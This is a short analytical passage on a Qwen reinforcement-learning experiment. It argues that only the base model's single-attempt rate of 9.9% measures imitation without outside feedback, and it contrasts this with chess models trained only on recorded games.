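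In the Qwen experiment, the success rate credited to imitation depends heavily on what one counts as imitation. The base model solved 9.9% of the training problems in one attempt. With 256 attempts and a checker, it solved 67.2%. This required no further training, but someone had to identify the correct answers. The reinforcement-trained model solved 42.5% in one attempt, mostly with solutions that the base model could produce but seldom did. Only the 9.9% measures imitation without outside feedback. To credit a frontier model's success to its human demonstrators, one would need to test the version that preceded reward training and report its results with and without a checker separately. The chess models that outperformed the weak human players they imitated are clearer evidence, because they trained only on recorded games.
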